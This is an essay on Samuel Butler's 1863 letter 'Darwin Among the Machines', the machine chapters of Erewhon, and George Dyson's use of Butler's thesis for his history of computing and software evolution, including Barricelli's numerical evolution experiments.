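# George Dyson on Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines"

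## Samuel Butler, George Dyson and the texts that connect them

"Darwin Among the Machines" is the title of both a letter by Samuel Butler and a book by George Dyson. Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published the letter under the name Cellarius in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. He argued that machines evolve much as animals and plants do, and will one day rule over people. In 1997 Dyson, a historian of technology, took the title and the thesis for a history of computing, *Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence*. He argued that software is evolving across computer networks and slipping out of human control. That July he published a long excerpt on the website Edge as *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*. John Brockman, who runs the site, wrote in an introduction that the book took "both its title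 and outlook" from Butler.

Butler is better known for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. He included an expanded version of the letter in the novel. Dyson returned to Butler in *Analogia* (2020).

### Butler in New Zealand

Butler (1835–1902) was the son of a clergyman and the grandson of a bishop, and his family expected him to enter the Church of England. After Cambridge he tried parish work in London, lost confidence in the Church's teaching, and asked to train as an artist instead. His father refused but, after long negotiation by letter, agreed to pay for him to emigrate and raise sheep. As Robinson recounts in *Samuel Butler, 1835–1902* (2008), he sailed on 30 September 1859, aged 23. Other settlers had already taken all the easily reached sheep country in the province of Canterbury, so he looked high in the Southern Alps and chose a site where Forest Creek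 runs into the Rangitata River. He and a rival who wanted the same land raced a hundred miles to Christchurch to register their claims, and Butler got the land. He called the run Mesopotamia, "between two rivers", and by 1864 he held 55,000 acres and employed seven men.

A bullock dray brought up Butler's piano and books, including Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which had been published while Butler was at sea. Butler read it in 1860 or 1861. He remembered living eighteen miles from the nearest house and three days' ride from a bookshop, and becoming "one of Mr Darwin's many enthusiastic admirers", in a passage his biographer Henry Festing Jones quoted in *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue* (1912).

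Butler's first piece on the subject was a dialogue, which *The Press* printed anonymously on 20 December 1862. The full text is in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker, C., finds Darwin's book cold and thinks it fatal to Christianity. The other, F., gets C. to accept the theory one premise at a time, using examples that any Canterbury farmer would have recognised.

The theory is natural selection, in which inherited variations that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over the generations. F. explains it with the cats that European settlers had brought to the province. The cats bred fast because they had plenty of quail to eat and no enemies. F. predicts that once they have finished off the quail and thinned out the larks, famine will kill the weaker and less cunning cats and leave the strongest and smartest. Kittens mostly resemble their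 parents but differ from them a little, and some of these differences pass on in turn. The breed therefore gradually improves, as a flock does when a farmer culls it, although nobody chooses which cats survive.

In Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, parents pass on traits that they acquired during their own lives. If a cat's hearing grew sharper through years of hunting larks, its kittens would be born with sharper hearing. Biologists now reject this as a general rule because, as far as anyone can tell, changes to an animal's body do not alter the genes it passes on in this directed way. The distinction was less clear in 1862. F. also supposes that a change of food or climate can alter a creature slightly and that its offspring may inherit the alteration, and Darwin allowed for such effects.

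On 17 January 1863 *The Press* ran an irritated response to the dialogue, an unsigned leading article called "Barrel-Organs". It opened with the idea that modern authors keep replaying ancient paradoxes. Butler believed that the Bishop of Wellington had written it. He replied on 21 February under the initials A.M., posing as a third party and criticising his own dialogue to keep up the pretence. The exchange went on until 22 June, so the letter about machines appeared during a quarrel over Darwin in the same newspaper.

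Darwin, meanwhile, had seen the dialogue. On 24 March, almost certainly in 1863, he posted the newspaper to an editor, hoping for a reprint. In the letter, which the Darwin Correspondence Project prints as Darwin's *To an editor*, he praised the piece for "giving so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. He was also struck that it came from a colony only twelve years old, where one might expect people to care only about material interests. Nobody has identified the editor. According to the notes in Epsilon's *To an editor*, an entry in an online catalogue of scientific correspondence, someone had sent Darwin the paper anonymously, and he guessed that the author was the geologist Julius von Haast. Haast was a friend of Butler's in Christchurch and apparently corrected Darwin.

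Darwin's praise was a considerable compliment to an unknown farmer who, by his own account, knew nothing about natural history, but it applied only to the dialogue, which accurately summarized Darwin's own theory. Darwin gave it nearly three months before *The Press* published the letter about machines. The dialogue was then lost for half a century. In 1912 Jones bought Darwin's letter from a London dealer and wrote to *The Press* asking for help, and the paper reprinted the dialogue that June.

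### The writings on machines

Butler left New Zealand in June 1864, took rooms in London and studied painting. He kept rewriting the machine argument for another eight years.

| Date | Text | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 1863 | "Darwin Among the Machines", *The Press*, signed Cellarius | Machines are evolving and will become the masters of humanity |
| 15 September 1863 | "From Our Mad Correspondent", *The Press*, signed Lunaticus | A comic letter, probably Butler's, on the evolution of communication |
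| 1 July 1865 | "The Mechanical Creation", *The Reasoner*, London | A longer version of the 1863 letter |
| 29 July 1865 | "Lucubratio Ebria", *The Press* | Machines as additional human limbs, not as a rival species |
| 1872 | *Erewhon*, chapters 23 to 25, "The Book of the Machines" | A treatise that persuaded a nation to destroy its machines |
| 1880 | *Unconscious Memory* | Butler's recollection of how the idea came to him |

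Some later writers date the first of these to 1865. A contributor to the blog Rough Type, who had known the letter mainly through quotations in Dyson's book, reposted it in full as an 1865 essay. These writers probably confused it with the two pieces that did come out in 1865. Butler himself gave the correct date, 13 June 1863, in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon* (1901), where he called the letter the part of the novel he wrote first.

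Butler's authorship of the Lunaticus letter is uncertain. He recalled in the same preface that a second article had followed shortly after the first, but he had no copy and had forgotten when it appeared. Primrose asked about it in a letter to *The Press*, "Butler and Mesopotamia" (1960). The newspaper answered with the Lunaticus letter of September 1863, which Joseph Jones had just argued was very likely Butler's. Robinson calls his authorship almost certain. He also describes the letter as an absurdist first version of "Darwin Among the Machines", which is hard to reconcile with its appearing three months later.

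If someone else wrote the Lunaticus letter, Dyson's claim that Butler foresaw the World Wide Web loses its most striking supporting passage. The biologist Lynn Margulis quoted the letter at length in *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), her review of Dyson's book for Times Higher Education, and followed the quotation with Dyson's claim. In the letter, Lunaticus looks forward to a time when a sheep farmer in a back-country hut can hear his wool sold in London and deal with the buyer himself, or listen to Handel from a London concert hall.

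According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of mechanical evolution, Butler wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" before "The Mechanical Creation", but it was published four weeks after the other 1865 essay because it had to travel from London to Christchurch. He had therefore tried out the friendlier view of machines, as extensions of the body, before he expanded the hostile one, and he used both in *Erewhon*. The Latin title means roughly "drunken night thoughts". In a covering letter reproduced by Darwin Online and apparently sent with this essay, Butler assured the recipient that he had written it "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

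Frederick Napier Broome, a friend from New Zealand, suggested making a book out of the newspaper pieces. *Erewhon* came out anonymously in March 1872, and the first 750 copies sold out within two months, helped by a rumour that the popular novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton had written it. Some critics thought the machine chapters mocked Darwin. Alarmed, Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May, insisting that he had developed the idea "for mere fun"; the letter accompanies Jones's article on the Darwin Online site. Darwin invited him to visit.

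Eight years later Butler gave a different account of the idea's origin. In the passage from *Unconscious Memory* that opens Dyson's excerpt, he recalled asking himself whether living things might simply be very intricate mechanisms. If so, he saw no reason why machines should not become complicated enough to count as alive, and "we were certainly doing our best to make them so". This account is more serious than the one he had given Darwin, but neither is ideal evidence. In 1872 he was trying not to offend a man he admired, and by 1880 he was looking back seventeen years and could no longer say whether his own dialogue had appeared in 1861 or 1862.

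Butler also came to oppose Darwin's account of evolution. From *Life and Habit* (1878) onwards he developed his own theory, in which memory and effort explained much of what Darwin had attributed to natural selection. In *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887) he argued that living things help to direct their own evolution, a position much closer to Lamarck's than to Darwin's.

### Dyson and his books

Dyson, born in 1953, grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, where his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, worked. His mother, Verena Huber-Dyson, was a mathematical logician. Danaylov mentions in *George Dyson on Turing's Cathedral* (2012) that Albert Einstein's secretary, Helen Dukas, used to babysit Dyson. The family's house was up the hill from the building where the mathematician John von Neumann and his engineers had built one of the first modern computers. Parts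 of early machines lay rusting in nearby barns, according to Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, a 1997 review that drew on a telephone interview with Dyson.

He did not follow his parents into science. At sixteen he left for British Columbia, where he later lived for three years in a tree house he had built ninety-five feet up a Douglas fir. The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021) includes his description of living there without a telephone or electric light, with "time beyond measure to think". He designed and built kayaks modelled on those of the Aleut people of Alaska. His first book, *Baidarka* (1986), was about these kayaks, and more than twenty publishers turned it down. He was in his kayak repair workshop when Salon telephoned him about the evolution of the internet.

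*Darwin Among the Machines* was Dyson's second book. He explained its purpose in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2000 lecture at Wake Forest University. He said he was a historian, not a futurist, and that he looked for people in the past who had "predicted the present", on the theory that they might also have seen a little further ahead. His publishers wanted "future" in the subtitle because the future sells better than history. He refused, and they settled on "evolution".

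Dyson called *Darwin among the Machines* "a catalog of beginnings" in Salon. The book starts with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who described reasoning as a kind of addition and subtraction, and runs to the internet of the 1990s. An unsigned 2003 review on a University of York website lists many of the people in between, including familiar figures from the history of computing, such as Gottfried Leibniz, Charles Babbage and Alan Turing, and less expected ones, such as the novelist Olaf Stapledon and the physicist André-Marie Ampère. Each chapter takes its title from an earlier work. Dyson tells how Herman Hollerith's punched cards rescued the American census of 1890, and he writes at length about Nils Barricelli, a mathematician who in 1953 ran self-reproducing numbers in the memory of von Neumann's computer.

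Margulis thought Dyson had built the whole story around the unresolved dispute between Butler and Darwin, and that he sided with Butler, as she did.

Dyson told the Wake Forest audience what drew him to Butler, but not how he first came across him. He introduced Butler as Darwin's "most vocal critic" and said he had taken his title from him. He said the 1863 letter looked like a spoof, but that Butler was "actually quite serious". He then read out a passage from 1887 in which Butler finds a kind of cunning at work within nature, and commented, "So he was saying what I'm saying". By Dyson's account, they both believed that evolution is itself an intelligent process.

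That conflates Butler's early and later views of Darwin, though Dyson is entitled to draw on both. Butler had broken with Darwin by the time he wrote the 1887 passage. When he wrote the 1863 letter that gave Dyson his title, he was a 27-year-old admirer of Darwin who had spent the previous months defending *On the Origin of Species* in the local paper. In 1865 he still wrote to Darwin that the book had "thoroughly fascinated" him.

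Dyson then wrote two more histories, *Project Orion* (2002), about a plan to drive a spaceship with nuclear explosions, and *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), about von Neumann's computer. *Analogia* is a stranger book, part history and part memoir. It divides the shared past of nature, people and machines into four epochs, in the last of which machines have passed beyond anyone's programmed control. Dyson also covers Leibniz at the court of Peter the Great, the US Army's use of a network of signalling mirrors to pursue the last free Apaches, and his own years in the tree house. Chivers, reviewing the book for *The Spectator* in *Where will our inventions lead?* (2020), loved the memoir but compared the whole to a series of introductions to a great work that never arrives. The last essay before Dyson's conclusion about machines and their masters is on *Erewhon*.

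## Butler's argument that machines evolve and will come to rule

### The letter of 1863

Butler wrote the letter to entertain newspaper readers and did not set out his reasoning in steps. It comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines descend, with modifications, from earlier machines. Butler traced them back to the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley, and then to the lever alone as the ancestor of them all.
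2. Usefulness to people decides which machines survive. "Subservience to the use of man", as he put it, does among machines what natural selection does among plants and animals.
3. Machines improve far faster than plants and animals do.
4. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, "which will be to them what intellect has been to the human race".
5. People depend on machines more every day, and more of them spend their working lives tending machines.
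6. Machines will therefore one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

To show how fast machines had improved, Butler compared a simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that the American botanist Asa Gray had already compared evolution with the improvement of boats in 1860, but Butler went further and declared a new kingdom of nature, which he called mechanical life. In his view, it had arisen after the animals, as the animals had arisen after the plants, and people had so far seen only its earliest forms.

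Butler's main example is the watch. Over the centuries, makers developed the big, clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century into timepieces small enough to carry in a pocket. Butler argued that this shrinking was not a decline, since some of the lowest vertebrates had also once been far larger than their more highly organised living relatives. If everybody came to carry a watch, he thought, clocks would die out like the ancient saurians and leave the watch as the last of its line.

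The development of timepieces has most of what natural selection needs. Timepieces vary, customers choose among them, and unpopular designs disappear. Heredity works differently, since a clock passes on features to a watch only through a watchmaker who has studied clocks. Alterations can still accumulate, because people can copy a design, alter it and copy the altered version.

Butler also claimed that some machines carry useless relics of their ancestry, as animals do. A friend who saw the manuscript asked for an example, and Butler pointed to the small bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. On early pipes it had been broad and flat, so a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking the wood. He thought such relics were rarer in machines because people select more promptly than nature, though he considered only nature infallible in the long run.

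### How service turns into rule

One objection to Butler's argument is that if people keep the machines that serve them best, they should end up with better and better servants. Butler was a sheep farmer, and generations of breeding for wool had not given sheep any influence over how the farm was run. In the letter, he answered this objection only by pointing to people's growing dependence on machines. He stated it much more fully in *Erewhon*: a machine that stops serving people dies out, a steam engine is only "a more economical kind of horse", and so machines must always remain below the people they serve.

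He replied that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". In his supporting thought experiment, people lose every machine, down to knives and clothing, along with all machine-made food and the knowledge of how to make more machines. They would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few stragglers who would soon be worse off than monkeys. He also argued that competition improves machines. Animals improve by struggling with one another, and people do the struggling that machines cannot, because anyone who neglects machines or makes do with inferior ones falls behind.

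The thought experiment shows that people need machines, but needing machines is different from obeying them. Butler's letter contains a counterexample. He observed that if every animal in Great Britain except man died, and foreign trade stopped at the same time, the loss of human life would be fearful. The British therefore depended on their cattle and sheep without being governed by them.

The argument from competition is much better because it explains how people can choose useful machines one at a time and still end up with a result none of them wanted. A mill owner buys the loom that helps his own mill, and he cannot safely stop buying unless his rivals stop too. But his rivals constrain him, not the looms. For the looms themselves to rule, they would have to want something and act on it, so the conclusion depends on the claim that self-regulation will grow into something like intellect.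 One of Butler's examples in *Erewhon* was the governor, a device that cuts the steam when an engine runs too fast. An engineer chooses the speed, though, and Butler never explained how a machine would begin to choose for itself.

In 1863 Butler imagined that the machines would rule mildly. People would become to them what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than they do in their present "wild state". The machines would feel no envy, greed or guilt. They would treat people kindly because they would need them as cooks, doctors, undertakers and above all midwives, and they would have no reason to eat people as people eat livestock.

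This protection would last only as long as the machines needed people. Butler wrote that people would always be the ones to help machines reproduce. A few lines later, he allowed that machines might eventually grow reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". The machines would then have much less reason to be kind, a consequence Butler did not pursue.

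Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against machines. He said people should destroy every machine at once and return to the primitive condition of the race. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he argued, it would prove that servitude had already begun and that people were "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

This reasoning is flawed because it treats any refusal to give up machines as an admission of being enslaved to them. People could not give up wheat without mass starvation either, but that does not make them slaves to wheat. The argument does contain a sensible point, which Butler made properly in *Erewhon*, that giving up machines becomes harder the longer people wait. A country that suddenly gave up steam would not return to its condition before steam, because its population had grown in the meantime. It would be as though the number of people had doubled overnight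 with no more food.

### What the Book of the Machines adds

In the novel, a professor of hypothetics makes the argument in a treatise. Hypothetics is the study of imaginary cases and the main subject at Erewhon's Colleges of Unreason. The narrator translates the treatise, leaving out the parts he cannot understand.

The professor begins with consciousness, which Butler had barely touched on in 1863. When the earth was a hot ball with a slowly cooling crust, an observer who knew no science would have thought it could never produce anything conscious, yet it did. The professor argues that machines could likewise become more conscious, even though they have little consciousness now.

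Butler then gives the example of a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window. If this behaviour counts as a low form of consciousness, a steam engine may have the beginnings of consciousness too. If it is purely mechanical, then human beings are descended from things that had no consciousness, and the descendants of the machines of his day might also become conscious.

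Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, divides the treatise and the reply to it into nine arguments. He objects that the first denies the uniformity of nature, the assumption that the processes scientists observe now have always been at work. This objection seems too harsh, because consciousness could have first appeared without any new law of nature, just as animal flight did. The argument's main weakness is that it removes one reason for thinking conscious machines impossible but gives no reason to expect them.

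The professor answers the objection that an engine has no will of its own by arguing that its driver has none either. The driver can stop the train whenever he likes, but he likes to only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys them because they give him food and warmth, and the engine runs because he gives it the same. The professor adds that the driver, like the engine, is predictable to anyone who knows enough about him.

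The professor is most ingenious in answering the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He argues that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. The bees are part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. He also addresses the possible objection that machines do not produce their own kind, as no thimble ever made a thimble. A butterfly directly produces only an egg that can become a caterpillar, and most ants and bees never breed at all. He compares a steam engine to "a city or society" rather than a single animal, with specialised machines to breed each part.

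Butler adds that machines might gain a full reproductive system, since they have recently gained a stomach, which was just as unlikely. A spade gets its energy through the stomach of the man who digs with it, but a steam engine has its own stomach, where it burns its own food.

The clover argument is a very good reply to the claim that machines are by definition sterile, but people differ from bees in one important way. A bee visiting clover for nectar has no idea that it is breeding clover, whereas engineers know what they are building and could decide to stop, unless competition prevents them. The clover argument therefore depends on the argument about competition.

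The professor is gloomier than Cellarius. He wonders whether each person will become an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid", a parasite living on the machines. He suspects that more men already tend machines than tend other men, counting stokers, colliers, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships. Cellarius looked forward to machines of perfect virtue, but the professor would never rely on a machine's conscience to keep people safe. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any machine that already exists.

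He accepts that people would die without any machines, so he asks for less than Cellarius did. He wants the country to destroy every improvement of the past three hundred years, though he would have preferred five hundred. The Erewhonians argue for several years over a kind of mangle, a laundry press popular with washerwomen. They finally rule it dangerous and settle on a limit of 271 years, just far enough back for the mangle to be destroyed too. Gillott's *Death by Mangle* uses this detail to explore the novel's ideas about domestic technology and eugenics.

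The victors wreck all the more complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. The accompanying civil war is said to halve the population. The enemies of machinery fight it with every modern weapon they have and invent several more. When the narrator arrives four or five hundred years later (Butler gives both figures), he rides into the capital along a road that was once a railway and sees a ruined station. Museums hold fragments of the old machines. The law treats anyone who invents something new as suffering from typhus, and Erewhon's courts punish illness as a crime.

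### Machines as extra limbs

Butler had written a reply to this argument seven years before the novel came out. In "Lucubratio Ebria" he criticized "a previous correspondent" of *The Press*, actually himself, for treating machines as animals and expecting them to triumph over people. Butler now argued that a machine is an additional limb. In his account, an ape learned to carry a stick and used it to lean on, to hit its younger brothers and as a lever. Its descendants could then add to their bodies on purpose, which no other animal had done, and man became a "vertebrate machinate mammal". Butler described an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book as a place for a man's memory, and a railway train as an enormous foot that five hundred people can own at once.

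In chapter 25 of *Erewhon*, Butler gave this argument to a second Erewhonian author, often in nearly the same words. He added the example of a man digging, whose spade lengthens his forearm and turns his hand into a joint. Critical Posthumanism's *Butler Samuel* counts the novel as a forerunner of the modern view that technology has always been part of being human.

If machines are limbs, asking whether they will rule over people makes no more sense than asking whether legs will. Competition continues, but between people with different equipment, and the better equipped prosper. Dependence on machines is also no longer sinister, because it is like depending on one's lungs.

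Limbs of this kind cost money. Butler reckoned that a man who could command a thousand horsepower was a more highly organised creature than a man who could command one, and he named the Rothschilds as the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. In the novel, the second author starts the Erewhonian custom of ranking people by their horsepower. Butler was making fun of people's respect for wealth, but he had also found a gap in his 1863 letter. There he had treated "man" as a single party that either commands machines or serves them, although most people who tended a steam engine at the time worked for its owner.

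The second author does see one danger, which is that machines make people's powers more equal and competition less severe, so weak bodies survive and pass on their weakness. The body might shrink to a useless remnant, like the bump on the pipe, leaving a person who is "nothing but soul and mechanism". The claim that machines make people's powers more equal is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that they have made the rich far more powerful than the poor.

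The Erewhonians decide that the professor wins the argument, but Butler eventually took the other side. In his 1901 preface, he recalled a second newspaper article that treated machines from "a different point of view" and led him to the theory of *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be quite sound. His description fits "Lucubratio Ebria" far better than it fits the Lunaticus letter, although he misremembered how soon the article had appeared.

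### Whether Butler meant it

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872* in Epsilon), Butler denied that he had meant his argument about machines seriously. He called machine supremacy an "obviously absurd theory" and said he had put it into his novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible". His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop. The bishop had argued that God's government in the Bible works on the same principles as the natural world, and that this resemblance helps to show that God made both. Butler told Darwin that he had hidden the target partly because the novel already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the joke. The admission was slightly awkward because Darwin had quoted the bishop's book at the front of the second edition of *On the Origin of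 Species*.

By the end of May, Butler had visited Darwin and written a new preface. In *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he told Darwin that the preface made clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines". In the preface, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and described the chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". He said he was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book he had in mind, but he did not name it.

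The novel gives this account some support. Straight after the machine chapters, the narrator describes the Erewhonians as "quick to offer up common sense at the shrine of logic" whenever a persuasive philosopher appears. The professor also draws on evolution throughout his treatise, yet in his closing appeal he says he would lose all self-respect if he believed that any ancestor of his, however remote, had been anything but human. Butler almost certainly expected his readers to notice the contradiction.

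But the bishop's book explains only the novel, not Butler's purpose in 1863. By his own account, he had the idea first and found a use for it later.

Scholars have mostly looked for the target in religion too. In a 1975 article in *Modern Philology*, Hans-Peter Breuer connected the chapters with the argument from design, which treats the order of nature as evidence of a designer. Atmore points to the clergyman William Paley, who in 1802 compared animals with machines to argue that someone must have designed them. Paley's famous example was a watch, which Butler had described as a little animal. Atmore also sees a dig at Darwin for conflating breeders' choices with natural selection, though he finds the novel less critical of Darwin than most readers suppose. He leaves open how seriously Butler expected readers to take him. According to the web page *Darwin among the Machines*, the American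 critic Lewis Mumford took all of the 1863 letter seriously except the call to destroy the machines.

Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, calls Butler "a satirist captured by a serious thought". The phrase describes Butler in his later books on evolution, but it also suits his writing on machines. Butler admitted in *Life and Habit* that he had not seriously believed in his subject when he began writing about it, and his friends complained that they could never tell whether he was joking. He probably never expected steam engines to take over the world, but he became interested in how much living things and machines have in common, and he kept working on that question long after the joke had served its purpose.

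If Butler wrote the professor's treatise as an example of bad reasoning, the fault lies in the steps from one likeness to another. An engine burns coal much as an animal digests food, but it does not follow that the engine will develop aims of its own. Without steps of that kind, the prediction that machines will come to rule has very little support. Butler's observations about people do not depend on machines being alive. Competition pushes people to adopt machines they might prefer to do without, and populations grow until they cannot manage without the machines. As the professor's opponents point out, most people will accept any arrangement that offers "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate".

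## Dyson's case that software evolves and escapes control

Butler wrote about iron machines, which people had to build one at a time. Dyson applied the argument to software, which people can copy instantly and send to any computer that will run it. They keep the programs that work and delete the others. Salon's reviewer explained that fragments of software spread across the internet much as strings of DNA spread through living cells. People are part of the system too, and Dyson said in the interview that the Net "wouldn't function for a minute" without everybody sitting at their desks.

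Dyson wrote that "all intelligence is collective," and he did not expect it to arise in a single brilliant program. He thought it could come from a billion microprocessors, as it does from a billion neurons, through the gradual build-up of small mistakes that happen to help. Such an intelligence would be under no one's control because it would not have been planned.

### Life that began twice

George Dyson took part of his biology from his father. In *Origins of Life* (1985), Freeman Dyson distinguished replication, which makes an exact copy, from reproduction, which makes a similar one. DNA replicates, while cells and cats only reproduce. He suggested that life began twice. Some early chemical systems had a metabolism, so they could take in energy, grow and split into roughly similar systems, but they copied nothing exactly. Other molecules could copy themselves exactly but had no metabolism,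 and perhaps began as parasites on the first systems. The union of the two would explain why every modern organism has both proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions, and nucleic acids, which carry the instructions. Freeman Dyson thought two such unlikely events were more plausible if they happened a long time apart.

In his 1997 excerpt, Dyson connected this to Butler by arguing that natural selection does not need exact copies, so it could have worked on the early systems for hundreds of millions of years. Because these systems had no separate instructions, any change to the body could pass directly to the offspring, as Lamarck had supposed. This supports Butler only a little, because his later theory also required the parent to have aimed at the change, and a parent can pass on an acquired change without having aimed at it.

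Dyson then applied his father's hypothesis to computers. He saw an "electronic metabolism" of hardware and power spreading around the world, full of replicating code, and thought the hypothesis predicted this. That is weak evidence, since engineers separated programs from hardware on purpose. Dyson also admitted that the hypothesis might be wrong about the first origin of life. Richard Mateosian, who reviewed *Darwin among the Machines* for the magazine *IEEE Micro* in August 1997, thought Dyson did little more than mention the idea.

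Symbiogenesis matters much more to his case. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky proposed the term in 1909 to describe the origin of complex organisms through the lasting union of simpler ones. A lichen, for example, is a fungus and an alga living together. The American biologist Edmund B. Wilson dismissed Merezhkovsky's account of the cell as "an entertaining fantasy", but Margulis later made the general idea respectable. Biologists now accept that mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Dyson explained the advantage of symbiogenesis by comparing evolution to writing a book. Chance would take far longer to produce a book from loose letters than from words, sentences and paragraphs that already made sense.

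### Barricelli's universe of numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, wanted to watch evolution under conditions he controlled completely. With bacteria or viruses, somebody could always offer a Lamarckian explanation of the results, but numbers in a computer could evolve only by the rules he gave them. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he wrote that the elements needed only to reproduce themselves and undergo hereditary changes.

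Barricelli arrived at the Institute for Advanced Study in the spring of 1953 and ran experiments there in 1953, 1954 and 1956. The computer had 40,960 bits of memory, about five kilobytes, and no operating system or programming language, so he wrote his instructions in binary. The hardware often failed. In his Wake Forest lecture, Dyson read out an engineer's logbook entry from April 1953, "Dr. Barricelli claims machine is wrong; code is right."

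Barricelli's universe was a ring of 512 cells. Each cell was empty or held a number, which he called a gene. He chose the starting numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck, and the computer then applied his rules to produce one generation after another.

The programming blog akkartik.name (2024) gives a simplified version of these rules. Each kind of number moves a fixed distance every generation. If a 3 moves three cells and lands where a 5 used to be, it leaves an extra copy of itself nearby, in a place that depends on the 5. If two numbers land in the same cell, both disappear. Barricelli's own collision rules were more complicated and could produce a new number, which counted as a mutation. A 3 on its own would travel round the ring for ever without multiplying. Barricelli chose the rules so that a gene could reproduce only when different genes were present.

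Within seconds, groups of numbers appeared that reproduced together. Barricelli called them numerical symbioorganisms. Some repaired themselves after he removed numbers at random, and two of them could cross to produce offspring with genes from both.

Then parasites, single genes that could use other organisms to multiply several times in a generation, overwhelmed the more complex groups. Barricelli changed the rules so that a parasite could reproduce only once per generation. Without their advantage in speed, parasites could hardly compete with better organised groups, and some developed into harmless or useful partners.

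The next problem was stagnation. Within a few hundred generations, one primitive variety would fill the whole ring, after which collisions produced no mutations and nothing changed. Other mutation rules reduced the universe to disorder, apparently because the last survivor was a parasite that had starved. To add variety, Barricelli used different mutation rules in different parts of the ring, ran several universes side by side with slightly different reproduction rules, and exchanged stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between them. Exchanges every 200 or 500 generations could break up the uniformity whenever one universe got stuck. He continued the experiments for more than 5,000 generations.

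Mutations were much more common than crossings, but most of the new varieties that spread came from crossings. Barricelli found that an organism could reach a point where changing any one gene made it weaker, although changing two or more together might make it stronger. Crossing could make several changes at once, using genes that already worked in another organism.

This result partly reflects the rules, since Barricelli had made cooperation a condition of reproducing. It cannot show how much crossing matters among animals. But *Symbiogenesis*, a 2026 paper, replicated his core findings, so they were not a quirk of one unreliable computer. The paper also extended the experiment from a line to a two-dimensional grid. Interaction between genes, rather than replication or mutation alone, started the self-replicating structures and kept them evolving.

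Barricelli warned against attributing to his numbers "a little too many of the properties of living beings", but he also denied that they were only models, because they really did reproduce. He thought it made no sense to ask whether they were alive until somebody had clearly defined "living". He recognized that their main limitation was that, however often they mutated, they would never become "anything more complex than plain numbers".

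To get further, Barricelli used IBM 704 computers in New York in 1959 and 1960 to evolve organisms that played Tac-Tix, a game on a six-by-six board. Their numbers now specified instructions for choosing moves, much as DNA specifies proteins, and the better players reproduced more. He estimated that they might need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours of computer time, to play as well as a complete human beginner. In 1963, on the large Atlas computer in Manchester, they briefly reached that standard but improved no further. He attributed this to limited computer time and the limited number of instructions each organism could use. In his 2000 lecture Dyson mistakenly said the game was chess, which makes the experiment sound more ambitious than it was.

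Barricelli kept working on the subject, and his last paper on it, published in 1987, suggested how to start evolving symbioorganisms that could develop their own language and technology. Taylor (2022), in *News archive*, made the paper available online. Dyson quotes Simen Gaure as saying that Barricelli "balanced on a thin line between being truly original and being a crank".

### Whether software evolves

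Dyson thought ordinary software had continued what Barricelli began. Programmers combined a computer's basic instructions into subroutines, subroutines into programs and programs into operating systems, and he regarded each step as symbiogenesis. IBM's model 650 came with 6,000 lines of code in 1954. The company's OS/360 operating system had nearly 400,000 instructions at its first release in 1966 and 2 million by the early 1970s. Popular programs helped sell the computers that ran them, and more computers meant more copies of the programs. Dyson told the Wake Forest audience that numbers had first proved useful for hydrogen bomb calculations and then for business, so people kept building them a larger universe to live in.

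Dyson applied Butler's idea of selection by usefulness to code. He himself raised the objection that people design, engineer and copy software, so it does not reproduce independently or vary at random as living things do. He replied that software should be compared with DNA, not with a whole organism. DNA needs a cell to copy it and carry out its instructions, just as a program needs a computer and its users. Dyson therefore thought software's dependence on a host strengthened the analogy.

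The reply works for copying, for much the same reason that Butler's clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bees. But it does not work for design, because mutations happen whether or not they would be useful, while a programmer who fixes a bug knows what the program ought to do and can test the repair before releasing it. By Dyson's own figure, OS/360 took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug. Software can still evolve in a looser sense, because users choose among programs and programmers build on the successful ones, but this falls well short of an intelligence emerging without anybody's direction.

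In a later interview, Cultural Daily's *Information Is Cheap, Meaning Is Expensive*, Dyson played down the gap between biological and computer code. He said that life got stuck with one early coding system and that computing is similarly constrained by its original protocols. He also said that computer code now evolves much faster than biological code. But much of that speed comes from design, since programmers do not have to wait for a lucky mistake.

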